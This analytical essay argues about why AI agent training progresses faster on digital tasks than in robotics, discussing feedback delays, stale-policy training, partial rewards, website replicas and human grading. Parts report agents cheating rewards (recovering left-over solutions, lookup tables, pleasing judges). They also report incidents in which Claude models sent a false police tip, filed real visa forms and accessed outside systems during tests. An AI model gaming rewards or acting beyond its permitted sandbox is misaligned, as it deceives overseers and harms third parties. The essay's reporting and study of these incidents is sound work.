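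METR's software tasks are also unusually suitable for training and testing because they are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Results are least certain for the longest tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The record shows fast progress on tasks that are easy to copy and check, but it includes too few other kinds of tasks to show that this ease caused the progress.

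### Was the shortage one of data?

The rival explanation is a shortage of training data, since robots had nothing like the human text and code that software agents started from. Aljalbout and colleagues credit large datasets with much of the progress in language and computer vision, and say robotics still lags behind in data.

Recent results show that training on broad data helps robots. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest robot tasks starts from a model pretrained on such data. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, covering 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a pretrained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes, and it performed nearly as well in new homes as a model that had been trained in them.

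The shortage of data can't explain everything, though. The simulated ants learned to walk, and the fish to swim, by trial and error in a good enough simulator, without a large collection of human examples.

The two explanations also overlap, because a simulator that makes feedback easy to get can also produce data. OmniReset's camera policies learned from 80,000 simulated attempts, while the comparison policy had only 100 real demonstrations. Their much higher success rate on the peg and the table leg may come as much from the extra data as from trial and error. Yin and colleagues found that going from 10,000 to 80,000 attempts made little difference in simulation but considerably improved results on the real arm.

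Existing data may determine how well a system performs at first, and feedback may determine how quickly it improves from there. This would fit computer use, which started far behind coding but followed a similar trend. But general model improvements could produce the same pattern, since they help with both coding and computer use.

Better evidence would come from cases where either good feedback or data is plentiful, but not both. Researchers could give agents a newly invented programming language with reliable tests and exact resets but no human examples. If the agents learned it quickly, that would show that good feedback can make up for missing data. Researchers could also give robots far more recorded experience without improving the simulators or adding practice. If the robots became much more dexterous, that would suggest a shortage of data had been holding them back.

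A more direct test would compare two handling tasks, such as fitting rigid blocks together and folding cloth. Researchers would use the same pretrained model, number of demonstrations and amount of simulated practice for each. If the real robot improved much more on the blocks, the likely reason would be that simulated feedback is more accurate for blocks than for cloth.

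## Why can a long digital task still give slow feedback?

If an agent needs eight hours to build a program, its trainer waits eight hours for the result, whether one copy is running or 100,000. When each policy update has to wait for a new attempt lasting T hours, k successive updates take at least k × T hours. For 500 updates, that is at least 4,000 hours, or about 167 days, if each attempt takes eight hours, and at least 25 hours if each takes three minutes.

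Extra copies can lengthen the wait, because trainers often compare several attempts at the same task and must wait for the slowest one to finish. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write whole software projects from a description, with 16 attempts per project. With the smaller of their two models, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average, but the slowest of the 16 took an average of 2.96 hours.

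Adding graphics processors does little to speed up a single attempt because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. According to Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, the speed of generating tokens often depends on how fast the processor can read its memory, which limits the benefit of adding processors.

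### Patel's argument and the replies

Two Anthropic researchers told Patel to expect, by the end of 2026, an AI that could do someone's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email. Writing in June, Patel (2025) disputed this forecast in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He objected that an agent must work for two hours before anyone can see whether it got such a task right. Reading a screen also takes more computation than reading text. He thought both problems would slow progress, and gave even odds that AI could do a small firm's taxes by 2028.

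In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), Patel returned to the argument that each unit of computation produces less feedback when an agent has to work for days before anyone can judge the result. But progress had stayed fast and might even have sped up, so he offered a prize for the best explanation of what was missing from the argument.

A long digital task need not mean a long wait for feedback. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a tax return breaks down into small jobs that a trainer can check separately, such as finding a receipt or filling in a field. He thinks most of the difficulty in using a computer lies in short actions like clicking the right button. METR (2026) partly supports him, giving poor perception as one reason why time horizons are so much shorter for visual computer use than for software. An agent can practise reading a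 screen on tasks that take seconds. But some mistakes only show up when the whole return is checked. For example, an agent could classify every receipt correctly and still overlook a bank account.

Another way to answer Patel is to reduce the number of updates. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks people learn on the job mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting quickly. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and are already shrinking. If an agent needed 20 updates instead of 500, training on an eight-hour task would take just under a week.

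*Why is AI still scaling?*, a response to Patel's contest, attributes progress more to better pretraining than to reinforcement learning. Pretraining on text avoids the delay because each predicted word can be checked immediately. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that labs may be using their processors far more efficiently, and that agents may have improved through traits such as persistence. Neither essay measures these effects. Fast progress shows that other gains have outweighed the delay so far, but progress might have been faster without it.

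### One verdict for many steps

A long task also yields less information per hour of work. One eight-hour attempt that ends in a pass or a fail provides at most one bit. In the same eight hours, an agent could make 160 three-minute attempts and get up to 160 bits. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

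Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and the policy gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes 36.6% of attempts, and learning to get one particular step right every time raises that to only 37.0%. To detect this difference in the final results at twice the standard error, a trainer would need about 136,000 attempts with the old policy and as many with the new one. Checking that step directly would take about 400 attempts with each. The larger set of attempts would also contain information about the other steps, but the trainer would still need a great many.

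Extra copies help with this noise. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on attempts that could last more than five hours, and gave every action by every agent in a team the same credit. Each update used 3,200 attempts at first and up to 14,400 later. Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Sharing credit this crudely can therefore work with enough attempts, at least when many tasks also give partial credit. When the trainer can restore the task to an earlier state, branching from snapshots gives more precise credit. *SERO* (2026) saves a snapshot at every step for this purpose.

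### Updating before every attempt has finished

A trainer can avoid much of the waiting by updating the policy with finished attempts while others are still running, as Amazon does. In the system described in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), some processors run the agents while others update the policy. When a new version is ready, the agents pause briefly, load it and continue, so several versions may contribute to one attempt. The system discards an attempt if too many versions have contributed to it.

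The price is that the learner uses results from an outdated policy. Let the lag, d, be the number of updates between the policy that started an attempt and the policy that learns from it. With a lag of up to d, the trainer can make d + 1 updates in the time one attempt takes. The minimum training time falls to about

k × T / (d + 1),

rounded up to a whole number of attempts.

| Largest lag allowed | Eight-hour task, 500 updates | Month-long task, 100 updates |
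|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 days | 8 years |
| 8 | 19 days | 1 year |
| 64 | 2.7 days | 2 months |

These are lower limits that assume the trainer has enough processors and that learning from old attempts works as well as learning from new ones. In *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by two founders of the company General Reasoning, Chengxi Taylor says that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. If attempts took weeks, the trainer would reach that maximum lag and the processors would have to wait.

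In the QwenGyre experiments, overlapping agent runs with training saved time on tasks that lasted hours. The system moves processors from running agents to training as attempts finish, then back again. With the larger model, at least 61% of the groups of attempts with complete records took four hours or more. QwenGyre made 48 updates in 75 hours, compared with 91 hours for a system that switched all its processors between the two jobs together and 135 hours for one with a fixed division. The model's score on building software projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. QwenGyre saved time by keeping processors busy, but each group still had to wait for its slowest attempt.

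Old attempts can mislead the learner even if it gives less weight to actions the new policy would rarely choose. Suppose an old policy opened the wrong file and never recovered. The new policy might notice the mistake and fix it, but the record still ends in failure, which makes opening that file look worse than it now is. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for both the change in which actions the policy chooses and the change in how well it recovers from them. On mathematics and search tasks, the method kept its gains at a lag of 64, with training steps 1.7 times as fast as when the trainer waited for every attempt. Most of the competing methods collapsed late in training on the search tasks. The experiments did not include attempts lasting hours.

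In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that even a lag of eight clearly slowed early learning in experiments on mathematics problems. They reduced the damage by discarding some outdated attempts, and matched the performance of training without lag using 47.1% less processor time. A simple age limit would discard too many attempts at hard problems, which tend to be long and so have more time to become outdated. The team therefore also measures how much the policy's predictions have changed for the text already written.

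A larger lag may also force the trainer to make smaller updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that, for a common training method without special corrections, training collapsed once the product of the lag and the learning rate passed a roughly constant limit. Near that limit, doubling the lag requires halving the learning rate. If the policy then improves half as much per update, the extra updates bring no net gain. Some developers accept idle capacity instead. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports a request load of about 63% of the maximum, partly because the team limits new work for older versions of the model.

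Other training methods may work better with out-of-date results. Evolution strategies test many slightly altered copies of a model and move it towards the ones that score well. Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, found only a small loss on a simulated shopping site even when every score was out of date. But the method needs to test many altered models, which takes many machine-hours when each test lasts hours.

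### Scoring work before it is finished

Another remedy is to give credit for partial progress. Zarov and colleagues chose many tasks in which the trainer can stop an agent at any time and still get a meaningful score, such as the value of an investment portfolio or the share of software tests passed. Wang and colleagues also scored whatever an agent had built when its time ran out. With their smaller model, 6.25% of attempts reached the working time limit but still produced usable results.

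Partial scores also protect useful behaviour. An agent may navigate a website correctly for an hour and then submit the wrong form. If training penalises the whole attempt, the agent may unlearn the navigation too. Amazon AGI Lab recommends giving credit at milestones where possible.

When a task has no natural milestones, another model can judge the steps. *Marathoner* (2026) adds 0.5 to the reward if a language model finds that the agent did something highly valuable late in a long attempt. Alternatively, a value model can predict the final result from the current state, as π∗0.6 does for robots. Taylor and Taylor point out that these predictions allow training to continue before an attempt ends, but any errors in them bias the policy.

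An agent can exploit any of these scores without reaching the final goal. An agent that earns credit for each passing test may rush through the easy ones and leave behind code that can't support the hard ones. One that earns a bonus from a judge may learn to do things that merely look valuable. Zarov and colleagues report that nearly all the public training tasks they used had problems, including rewards that agents could cheat. The cheats they list include recovering solutions left in the environment and building lookup tables. Finding and fixing such loopholes uses up some of the time that faster feedback saves.

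### Practising on shorter tasks

A trainer can also use short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. Zarov and colleagues started with a time limit of two hours and raised it steadily to just over five over 200 updates. If every update waited for a full attempt, this schedule would take about 700 hours, compared with 1,000 at a constant five-hour limit. They did not measure how much time the schedule saved in practice.

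They then tested the model with a 12-hour limit, more than twice as long as any in training. On EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering tasks, the average score rose from 8.1% before reinforcement learning to 18.9% after it. Some of what the model learned in shorter attempts therefore carried over. Without a model trained on 12-hour attempts for comparison, we can't tell how much was lost.

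Skills can also carry over between different kinds of work. Amazon AGI Lab found that extra training on mathematics and coding improved a model's performance on web tasks, even without web training. In one example, the model worked out which menus probably led to a shop's customer reviews, while the earlier version kept scrolling and gave up. The lab reports this only for its internal tests.

Patel doubts that such transfer goes far enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that many companies build training tasks for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that labs would not need to teach these skills one by one if models learned as people do. Some abilities may also need long practice. Goedecke guesses that training on longer and longer attempts made models less likely to give up, and a three-minute task would hardly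 test that persistence.

### Faster thinking

Faster model output can shorten the attempt itself considerably, because sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. Suppose generating model output takes up 80% of an eight-hour attempt. A model that runs five times as fast cuts the attempt to 2.9 hours, so 500 successive updates take 60 days instead of 167. The attempt can never take less than 1.6 hours, because the other software needs that long. A robot gains much less from a faster processor, because it spends most of its time moving, and its motors and the objects it handles limit how quickly it can move safely.

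Vladimir Nesov notes in a forum post that when long attempts run on old, slow processors, fewer updates fit into a few months.

Agents can also divide a task among themselves. In Zarov and colleagues' tests, a team of agents achieved about the same average score as one agent that wrote the same amount of text, in roughly a third of the time. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times for standard hardware rather than measuring them. The benefit depends on how easily the work divides. Teams did better on research and professional tasks, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a team scored 41.6%, compared with 48.3% for one agent. Teams also spend time on planning and messages. On EdgeBench, they started more slowly and overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours.

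### When the experiment is a training run

Machine-learning research is digital, but many of its questions need an experiment, which may be a training run that takes days on scarce chips. An agent can write the code in minutes but then has to wait for the run to finish. By contrast, work in mathematics can be almost entirely thinking. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

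QwenGyre's larger training run used 192 server nodes for 75 hours. Running continuously, those machines could complete about 116 such runs a year, no matter how quickly researchers came up with ideas. If a researcher spends 40 hours planning and coding before a run of this length, an AI that did this work instantly would cut the cycle from 115 hours to 75, making research about 1.5 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require faster chips or shorter experiments.

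More chips, like more robots, let a lab run more experiments at once. Wang and colleagues ran tests of 12 updates each with the smaller model to compare ways of dividing up their processors. Ten of these tests took 16 to 33 hours each on 32 nodes, or 227 hours in total. A lab with 320 nodes could run all ten at once and finish in 33 hours. Chips are easier to share than robots, though, because a lab can switch them between experiments by loading different files.

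Tests like these use a smaller model and fewer updates than the full experiment. They correctly showed that QwenGyre would be the fastest system, but they poorly predicted how the alternatives would compare. The fixed division of processors took only 8% longer than switching them all together in the small test, but 47% longer in the full run. One likely reason is that the larger model's attempts more often ran close to the time limit, which changed when processors became free.

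A short experiment can also miss a failure that appears late. Several methods in Hu and colleagues' comparison would have seemed to work if the search experiment had stopped before they collapsed. Researchers can sometimes predict these failures from a pattern in small experiments, such as the limit on lag multiplied by learning rate. The evidence for that limit comes from experiments with Llama models, including one with three billion parameters, so a lab would still have to check it on a much larger model.

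Small experiments may also lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Ross Taylor recalls that his team at Meta used reinforcement learning to improve the written reasoning of Llama 2 models. The models' math scores rose, but they did not learn to correct themselves, as later reasoning models did. He attributes the later models' success to better starting models, more computation and room for longer text. A team that judged the method only by its results on Llama 2 would have underestimated it.

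How much chips will limit automated research therefore depends partly on how often small experiments can replace large ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, also quoted by Mowshowitz, expects progress in algorithms to accelerate once AI surpasses people at coding, and again once it automates research as a whole. Patel notes that the computation used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and argues that limits on chips, power and money will prevent this from continuing beyond the decade. After that, he expects progress to depend mostly on better algorithms, but testing them also uses chips.

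Estimates of the cost of a single experiment vary widely. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an estimate of $10 to $1,000 for reinforcement learning on one hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 long attempts. The commenter thinks this is 10 to 100 times too low, and guesses that labs want about 100 updates. How much automated research would slow down also depends on how many experiments each discovery needs.

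Better reasoning can make some of those experiments unnecessary. Goedecke repeats a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in too imprecise a format, which can ruin the result. An agent that spotted such a bug by reading the code could prevent a wasted training run. But reading the code would not reliably show whether a new training method will collapse after several hundred updates, so someone still has to run it.

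## What happens when a task touches systems that cannot be copied?

Many useful digital tasks depend on live systems that the trainer can't copy, restore or speed up, such as an airline's booking site, a bank or a government form. By contrast, a lab that waits days for a training run owns the machines and can start the run again.

Suppose an agent has to move an employee's business trip from Tuesday to Thursday. It finds a new flight, asks the employee's manager for approval, changes the booking and pays the difference in fare. Then it updates the company's travel database and emails the hotel. A trainer can simulate all this in a sandbox and run a thousand copies. Every step loses some of the advantages of digital practice when the agent works on the live services.

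| Step | In the sandbox | On the live services |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flight | The same fares appear in every attempt | Fares change, and the site may block automated visitors |
| Get approval | A program answers at once | The manager answers when free |
| Change the booking and pay | Only entries in a test database change | Real money moves, and a refund may take days |
| Update the database | A snapshot restores it | A second change can reverse the first, if nobody has used the record since |
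| Email the hotel | The message stays in the sandbox | The hotel has read it |

### Blocked visitors, rate limits and changing sites

Even the first step, which changes nothing on the airline's site, can be hard to practise. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that builds copies of websites for training agents, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test that runs on live websites. In WebVoyager, another live test, 22% of tasks were out of date because the sites had changed.

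A blocked attempt looks like a failure but contains no information about the policy. If sites block 38% of tasks and the policy solves half of the rest, its measured success rate is 31%. Intermittent blocking is worse for learning, because training then rewards whatever the agent happened to do in the attempts that got through. *Weblica* (2026), another project on training environments for web agents, attributes unstable training on live sites to timeouts and bot detection. According to Amazon AGI Lab, one of the problems a training system has to solve is whether to mark an attempt as failed or invalid.

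Many services also limit how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. Suppose the airline allows 60 requests a minute and each attempt makes 30. The site could then handle two attempts a minute, so 100,000 attempts would take about 35 days, however many sandboxes the trainer has. The fleet of 96 robots, working without pause, would need about 22 days for the same number of half-hour attempts.

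Websites also change without notice. Amazon AGI Lab points out that if a site's layout changes overnight, a correct attempt from yesterday can become a misleading example today. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed an early example of this problem in *DigiRL*, where they trained an agent to operate Android phones with real apps and websites. When they stopped updating the agent, it got worse as the sites changed, while continued training kept its performance up. *TimeWarp* (2026) studies such changes using several versions of the same copied websites, because real sites change too slowly and unpredictably for a controlled experiment.

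Sites that change between attempts also make those attempts harder to compare. If one agent finds a cheap seat on Thursday and the next finds the flight full, the second may have done nothing wrong. Branching from a shared state would normally remove this luck, but the trainer can't return the airline to the moment before the seat was sold.

Other delays depend on calendar time. If the trainer must wait a week for the old ticket's refund before judging the trip change, 500 successive updates take almost ten years, however many attempts run at once. In a sandbox, the trainer can set the clock forward, but this only helps if the simulated bank handles refunds as the real one does.

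### Undo, approval and managed remote state

Some services let customers reverse an action. An airline may refund a ticket that a customer cancels within a day, and deleted files often stay in a recycling folder for weeks. Some email programs wait a few seconds before sending a message so that the user can undo it. These features were designed for occasional mistakes, and they suit training poorly. An agent that books and cancels a thousand seats a day would probably lose its account, and until then its bookings would keep other travellers from getting seats.

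A program can also hold an agent's action, such as an email or a payment, in a queue until someone approves it. If the reviewer rejects it, no outside system has changed. But if the email asks a hotel whether it has a room on Thursday, the agent can't get an answer until the email is sent, so it has to stop or continue on a guess. Approval also takes human time. At one minute per payment, a reviewer would need 1,667 hours to check 100,000 attempts with one payment each.

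A third approach is to undo changes to a remote system by making further changes. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also restores the agent's sandbox. Planarian saves the local files and running programs in a snapshot. It also sends the agent's requests to a remote service through a proxy, an intermediary program that records how to undo each request.

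The prototype does this for databases that use SQL, a standard language for reading and changing records. When the agent changes the trip's date in the company database, the proxy runs three commands as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none does:

1. It copies the rows that the request will alter.
2. It carries out the request.
3. It records which rows the request affected, including any it added.

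To go back, Planarian restores the copied values and deletes the added rows, working from the latest request to the earliest. It stops the sandbox first and restarts the local programs only once the database and the files are back in their earlier state. Otherwise a report on the agent's disk might describe database changes that no longer exist.

This protection adds little time. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests from 50 database tasks, taking a snapshot after every request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database. The tasks took 3% longer in total, although each database request took about 1.3 times as long.

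Planarian rejects a request before running it if it can't construct an undo action. The prototype can undo only database changes, so it could not send the email to the hotel, pay the airline or change the booking on the airline's site. Someone could write undo rules for other services, but those rules could not undo a cancellation fee or a message the hotel has already read.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. Suppose the agent moves the trip, a clerk records an expense in the same row, and the agent then rolls back. Restoring the old row could erase the clerk's entry. Even if nobody else edits the row, the database may have triggered an automatic message to the employee, and restoring the row cannot recall it.

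Forking is even more limited. Planarian can copy the local sandbox, but the copy can't use the remote service unless that service can create independent branches of its own data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. Attempts that share an ordinary database have to take turns, so eight two-hour attempts would take 16 hours instead of two, unless the trainer can set up eight separate databases.

After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's conversation intact and adds a note about the restored state and what happened last time, so an agent doing a real job can avoid repeating its mistake. But the reset is not exact for training methods that compare several continuations from one state, because the second continuation starts with knowledge the first lacked.

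### Recorded responses and replica websites

Trainers avoid most of these problems by keeping agents off live sites. The simplest substitute is a recording, in which a program saves a website's reply to each request and returns it when an agent repeats the request. Recordings work well for reading pages, and they never change. But they contain no reply to a search that nobody made during recording, and a recorded checkout page can't process a new order. *Weblica* therefore combines cached pages with websites that a language model generates.

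A replica is a working imitation of a website, with its own pages, database and accounts. For *WebHarbor*, 57 volunteers and their coding agents built 153 replicas in about five months. Copying all of Amazon's shop would be impractical, so each replica includes what a list of tasks requires, plus similar products and other distractions that make shortcuts harder. About a third of the 3,518 tasks require the agent to log in, and about a third involve making lasting changes, such as placing an order. Resetting a replica takes 6.7 seconds on average.

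Building good replicas took human review as well as coding. In a pilot with 26 replicas, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. Coding agents often missed these faults. Each replica went through two or three rounds of review of one to two hours each, for a total of about 300 to 900 hours across the full set.

The project tested four agents on live WebVoyager sites and on replicas of the same sites. All four scored higher on the replicas, by between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points, and they ranked in the same order. The team attributes the higher scores to the replicas having no blocking or outdated content. But the gaps between agents changed a lot. GPT-5.1 trailed the best agent by 18.2 points on the live sites and 3.8 on the replicas. A replica may therefore show which of two agents is better but give a poor estimate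 of how much better it is.

Training on replicas carried over to live sites surprisingly well. WebHarbor took a small model that an earlier project, OpenWebRL, had trained further on live websites, and trained it on replicas with the same learning method. WebArena, the third test below, is a separately built set of self-hosted websites.

| Success rate | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (self-hosted) |
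|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| Trained further on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| Trained further on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

The agent trained on only 123 replicas did better on all three tests than the agent trained on 704 live sites. Those replicas included no WebVoyager sites. They probably included many Online-Mind2Web sites, since the project copied all of them and held back only 30 replicas, but that test's tasks were not used in training.

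The live comparison is less controlled than the table suggests. The scores exclude attempts that a site blocked, and the team took the competing agent's live scores from the OpenWebRL paper, so the two agents faced the sites at different times. The team also trained only one model. On the project's own replica test, the new agent passed 30.0% of tasks according to scripted checks, barely more than the starting model's 29.1%. A judging agent found a larger gain, with pass rates of 41.5% for the new agent and 35.5% for the starting model. The gain on the scripted checks may be small because training rewarded the agent's final answer, while the scripts also inspect changes to the site.

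The live tests also provide little evidence about payments and bookings, because 128 of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents involved only finding information. The replica-trained agent did well on logins and transactions in WebArena, but WebArena also uses copied sites. Whether practice on replicas prepares an agent for irreversible actions on live sites is therefore still largely untested.

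Replicas leave out some of what makes live sites difficult. *WebHarbor* replaces live price feeds and interactive maps with approximations or fixed content, and it can't reproduce personalised pages or every change to the real sites. *WebForge* (2026), which generates websites for testing agents, adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. According to Amazon AGI Lab, an agent that trains on a site where only the expected buttons work learns a single route and fails when something unexpected happens.

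A strong agent can also solve so many of the tasks in a set of replicas that few failures are left to learn from. GPT-6 Astra, using the screen as a person would, passed 86.7% of WebHarbor's test tasks by scripted checks and 95.4% according to the judging agent. When such a model still fails on live sites, the cause may mostly be situations that the replicas' builders did not think to include.

### Is digital failure harmless?

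An untrained web agent may press random buttons, delete data or buy something for $5,000, which is why Amazon AGI Lab keeps half-trained agents off the open web. Digital failures are harmless only while the agent's actions stay inside a sandbox.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified every agency involved.

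In a test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a made-up tip through the page's form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

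The most important feedback therefore arrived 72 days after the action. A robot that breaks a glass usually leaves visible evidence, but a web form may accept a false statement and display a thank-you message. If this had been a training attempt, the policy could have been updated hundreds of times before anyone marked the action as bad, and a verifier that checked only for a completed form would have rewarded the action.

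During tests, Anthropic's AI also filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that none had been processed when they came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the filings happened after practice environments failed to load. If so, an ordinary technical fault in a replica was enough to make a practice task produce real applications.

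Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the open internet. To find other cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no others as severe, but the search shows how much work it can take to find out whether digital practice has caused harm.

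In other tests, testers deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time but no longer is.

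Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response to the October cases. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The suspension prevents further accidents of this kind, but it also removes a source of feedback. While it lasts, those evaluations can't measure how a model behaves on a live site that has changed overnight or displays an unexpected question. Replicas can cover part of this, but the failures Anthropic most needs to find may depend on details a replica lacks.

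Rare harmful actions happen more often at scale. If one attempt in 100,000 submits something it shouldn't to a live service, a system that runs 3 million attempts a day causes 30 incidents daily. At the same rate, the 96 packing robots would take weeks to cause one, because they made fewer than 10,000 attempts in a day. Each robot failure may be much worse, but people can watch 96 robots more easily than 3 million attempts.

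### The comparison with self-driving cars

Karpathy, who spent five years working on self-driving at Tesla, thinks the serious consequences of failure will slow the development of software agents as they did that of self-driving cars. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he argued that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the beginning. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. When failures have serious consequences, a product needs several of these steps. He applies this to production software too, because a single mistake can create a security hole.

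Testing adds another burden, which grows faster than the engineering work. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in n attempts, a tester needs about 3n successful attempts in a row. That means 300 attempts for a success rate of 99%, 3,000 for 99.9% and 30,000 for 99.99%. A large sandbox system could run 30,000 trip changes in an afternoon, but a company that changes 50 real trips a day would need 600 days.

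Software companies can limit the harm from live failures by releasing a new version to only a small share of customers at first. Suppose a booking service handles 100,000 changes a day and a new version gets one in a thousand wrong. Releasing it to everyone would cause 100 mistakes a day, while releasing it to 1% of customers would cause one. But engineers would then need a hundred times as long to collect the same number of failures to learn from. Car companies face the same tradeoff when they start with a few vehicles in one city.

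Engineers can also restore the previous version of a program within minutes. This stops new mistakes, but someone still has to correct the wrong bookings and return the payments. If the faulty version exposed customers' passport numbers, restoring the old one doesn't make them secret again. This supports Karpathy's point about security, since one flaw in a widely used program can affect millions of people at once, while a car crash harms those nearby.

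Most software mistakes injure nobody, so many digital tasks need less reliability than driving. Suppose having a person check a booking costs $2, the check catches every error, and an unnoticed error costs $400. Letting the agent work unchecked is then cheaper once it gets fewer than one booking in 200 wrong. No city would accept a taxi that crashed once in 200 trips. A company can also start using the agent earlier, with a person checking its work, and collect real examples while the agent improves.

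METR's time horizons can't show whether Karpathy is right about software, because they measure the length of tasks that agents complete half the time. An agent could improve quickly on that measure while the last few failures in a thousand attempts remained hard to eliminate.

His comparison also fits some digital tasks better than others. When an agent repairs a program, engineers can run the repaired version on copied data as often as they like before a customer uses it. An agent that pays suppliers can learn the usual cases in a replica, but it encounters rare ones, such as a company that changes its name and bank account in the same week, only when they happen with real suppliers.

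## When must the feedback come from people?

Even an exact copy of a booking site doesn't include the manager who approves the trip or the employee who takes it. People can give feedback by judging finished work, as an accountant does when checking a tax return, or by taking part in the task as customers, colleagues or pupils. The result that matters may also be a change in their own lives, such as what a pupil still knows at the end of term.

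Each role slows feedback for a different reason. Judging takes experts' time, though software can do much of it. Participants answer at their own pace and can't be reset to an earlier state. Changes in people's lives take weeks or years to appear, and adding computers doesn't shorten the wait.

### Judging finished work

Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to judge one attempt at a tax return. Judging 100,000 attempts would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. A hundred experts could finish in three months, but at $100 an hour the work would cost $5 million either way. People also marked every attempt in the 96-robot study, but they didn't need expertise to see whether a phone was in its box.

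With a written scoring guide, the expert does most of the work before training. The expert lists what a good answer must contain, and a program or language model checks each attempt against the list. If the 100,000 attempts cover 1,000 tasks and each guide takes two hours to write, the guides take 2,000 hours. Rechecking one attempt in a hundred adds 500 hours, for a total of 2,500, a twentieth of the time the expert would need to check every attempt.

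Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, divided the work between doctors and a program. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, for ten medical scenarios. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A program then scored 2,400 responses from the public, allowing for misspellings. On the 200 hand-scored answers that the team used to tune the program, 95.8% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 95.8% of the correct answers.

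Matching names is enough to grade a short list of conditions, but longer work needs a language model as the judge. WildBench, a test built from real conversations with chatbots, gives the judge a checklist for each conversation, with 11.4 items on average. One item is whether the reply acknowledges that the user disliked most of the television shows suggested earlier. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildBench scores closely track the ratings chatbots earn from human votes (r² = 0.94).

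Model judges can still badly misjudge individual qualities. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. After each conversation, both the person and GPT-5.1 rated the agent. On average, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

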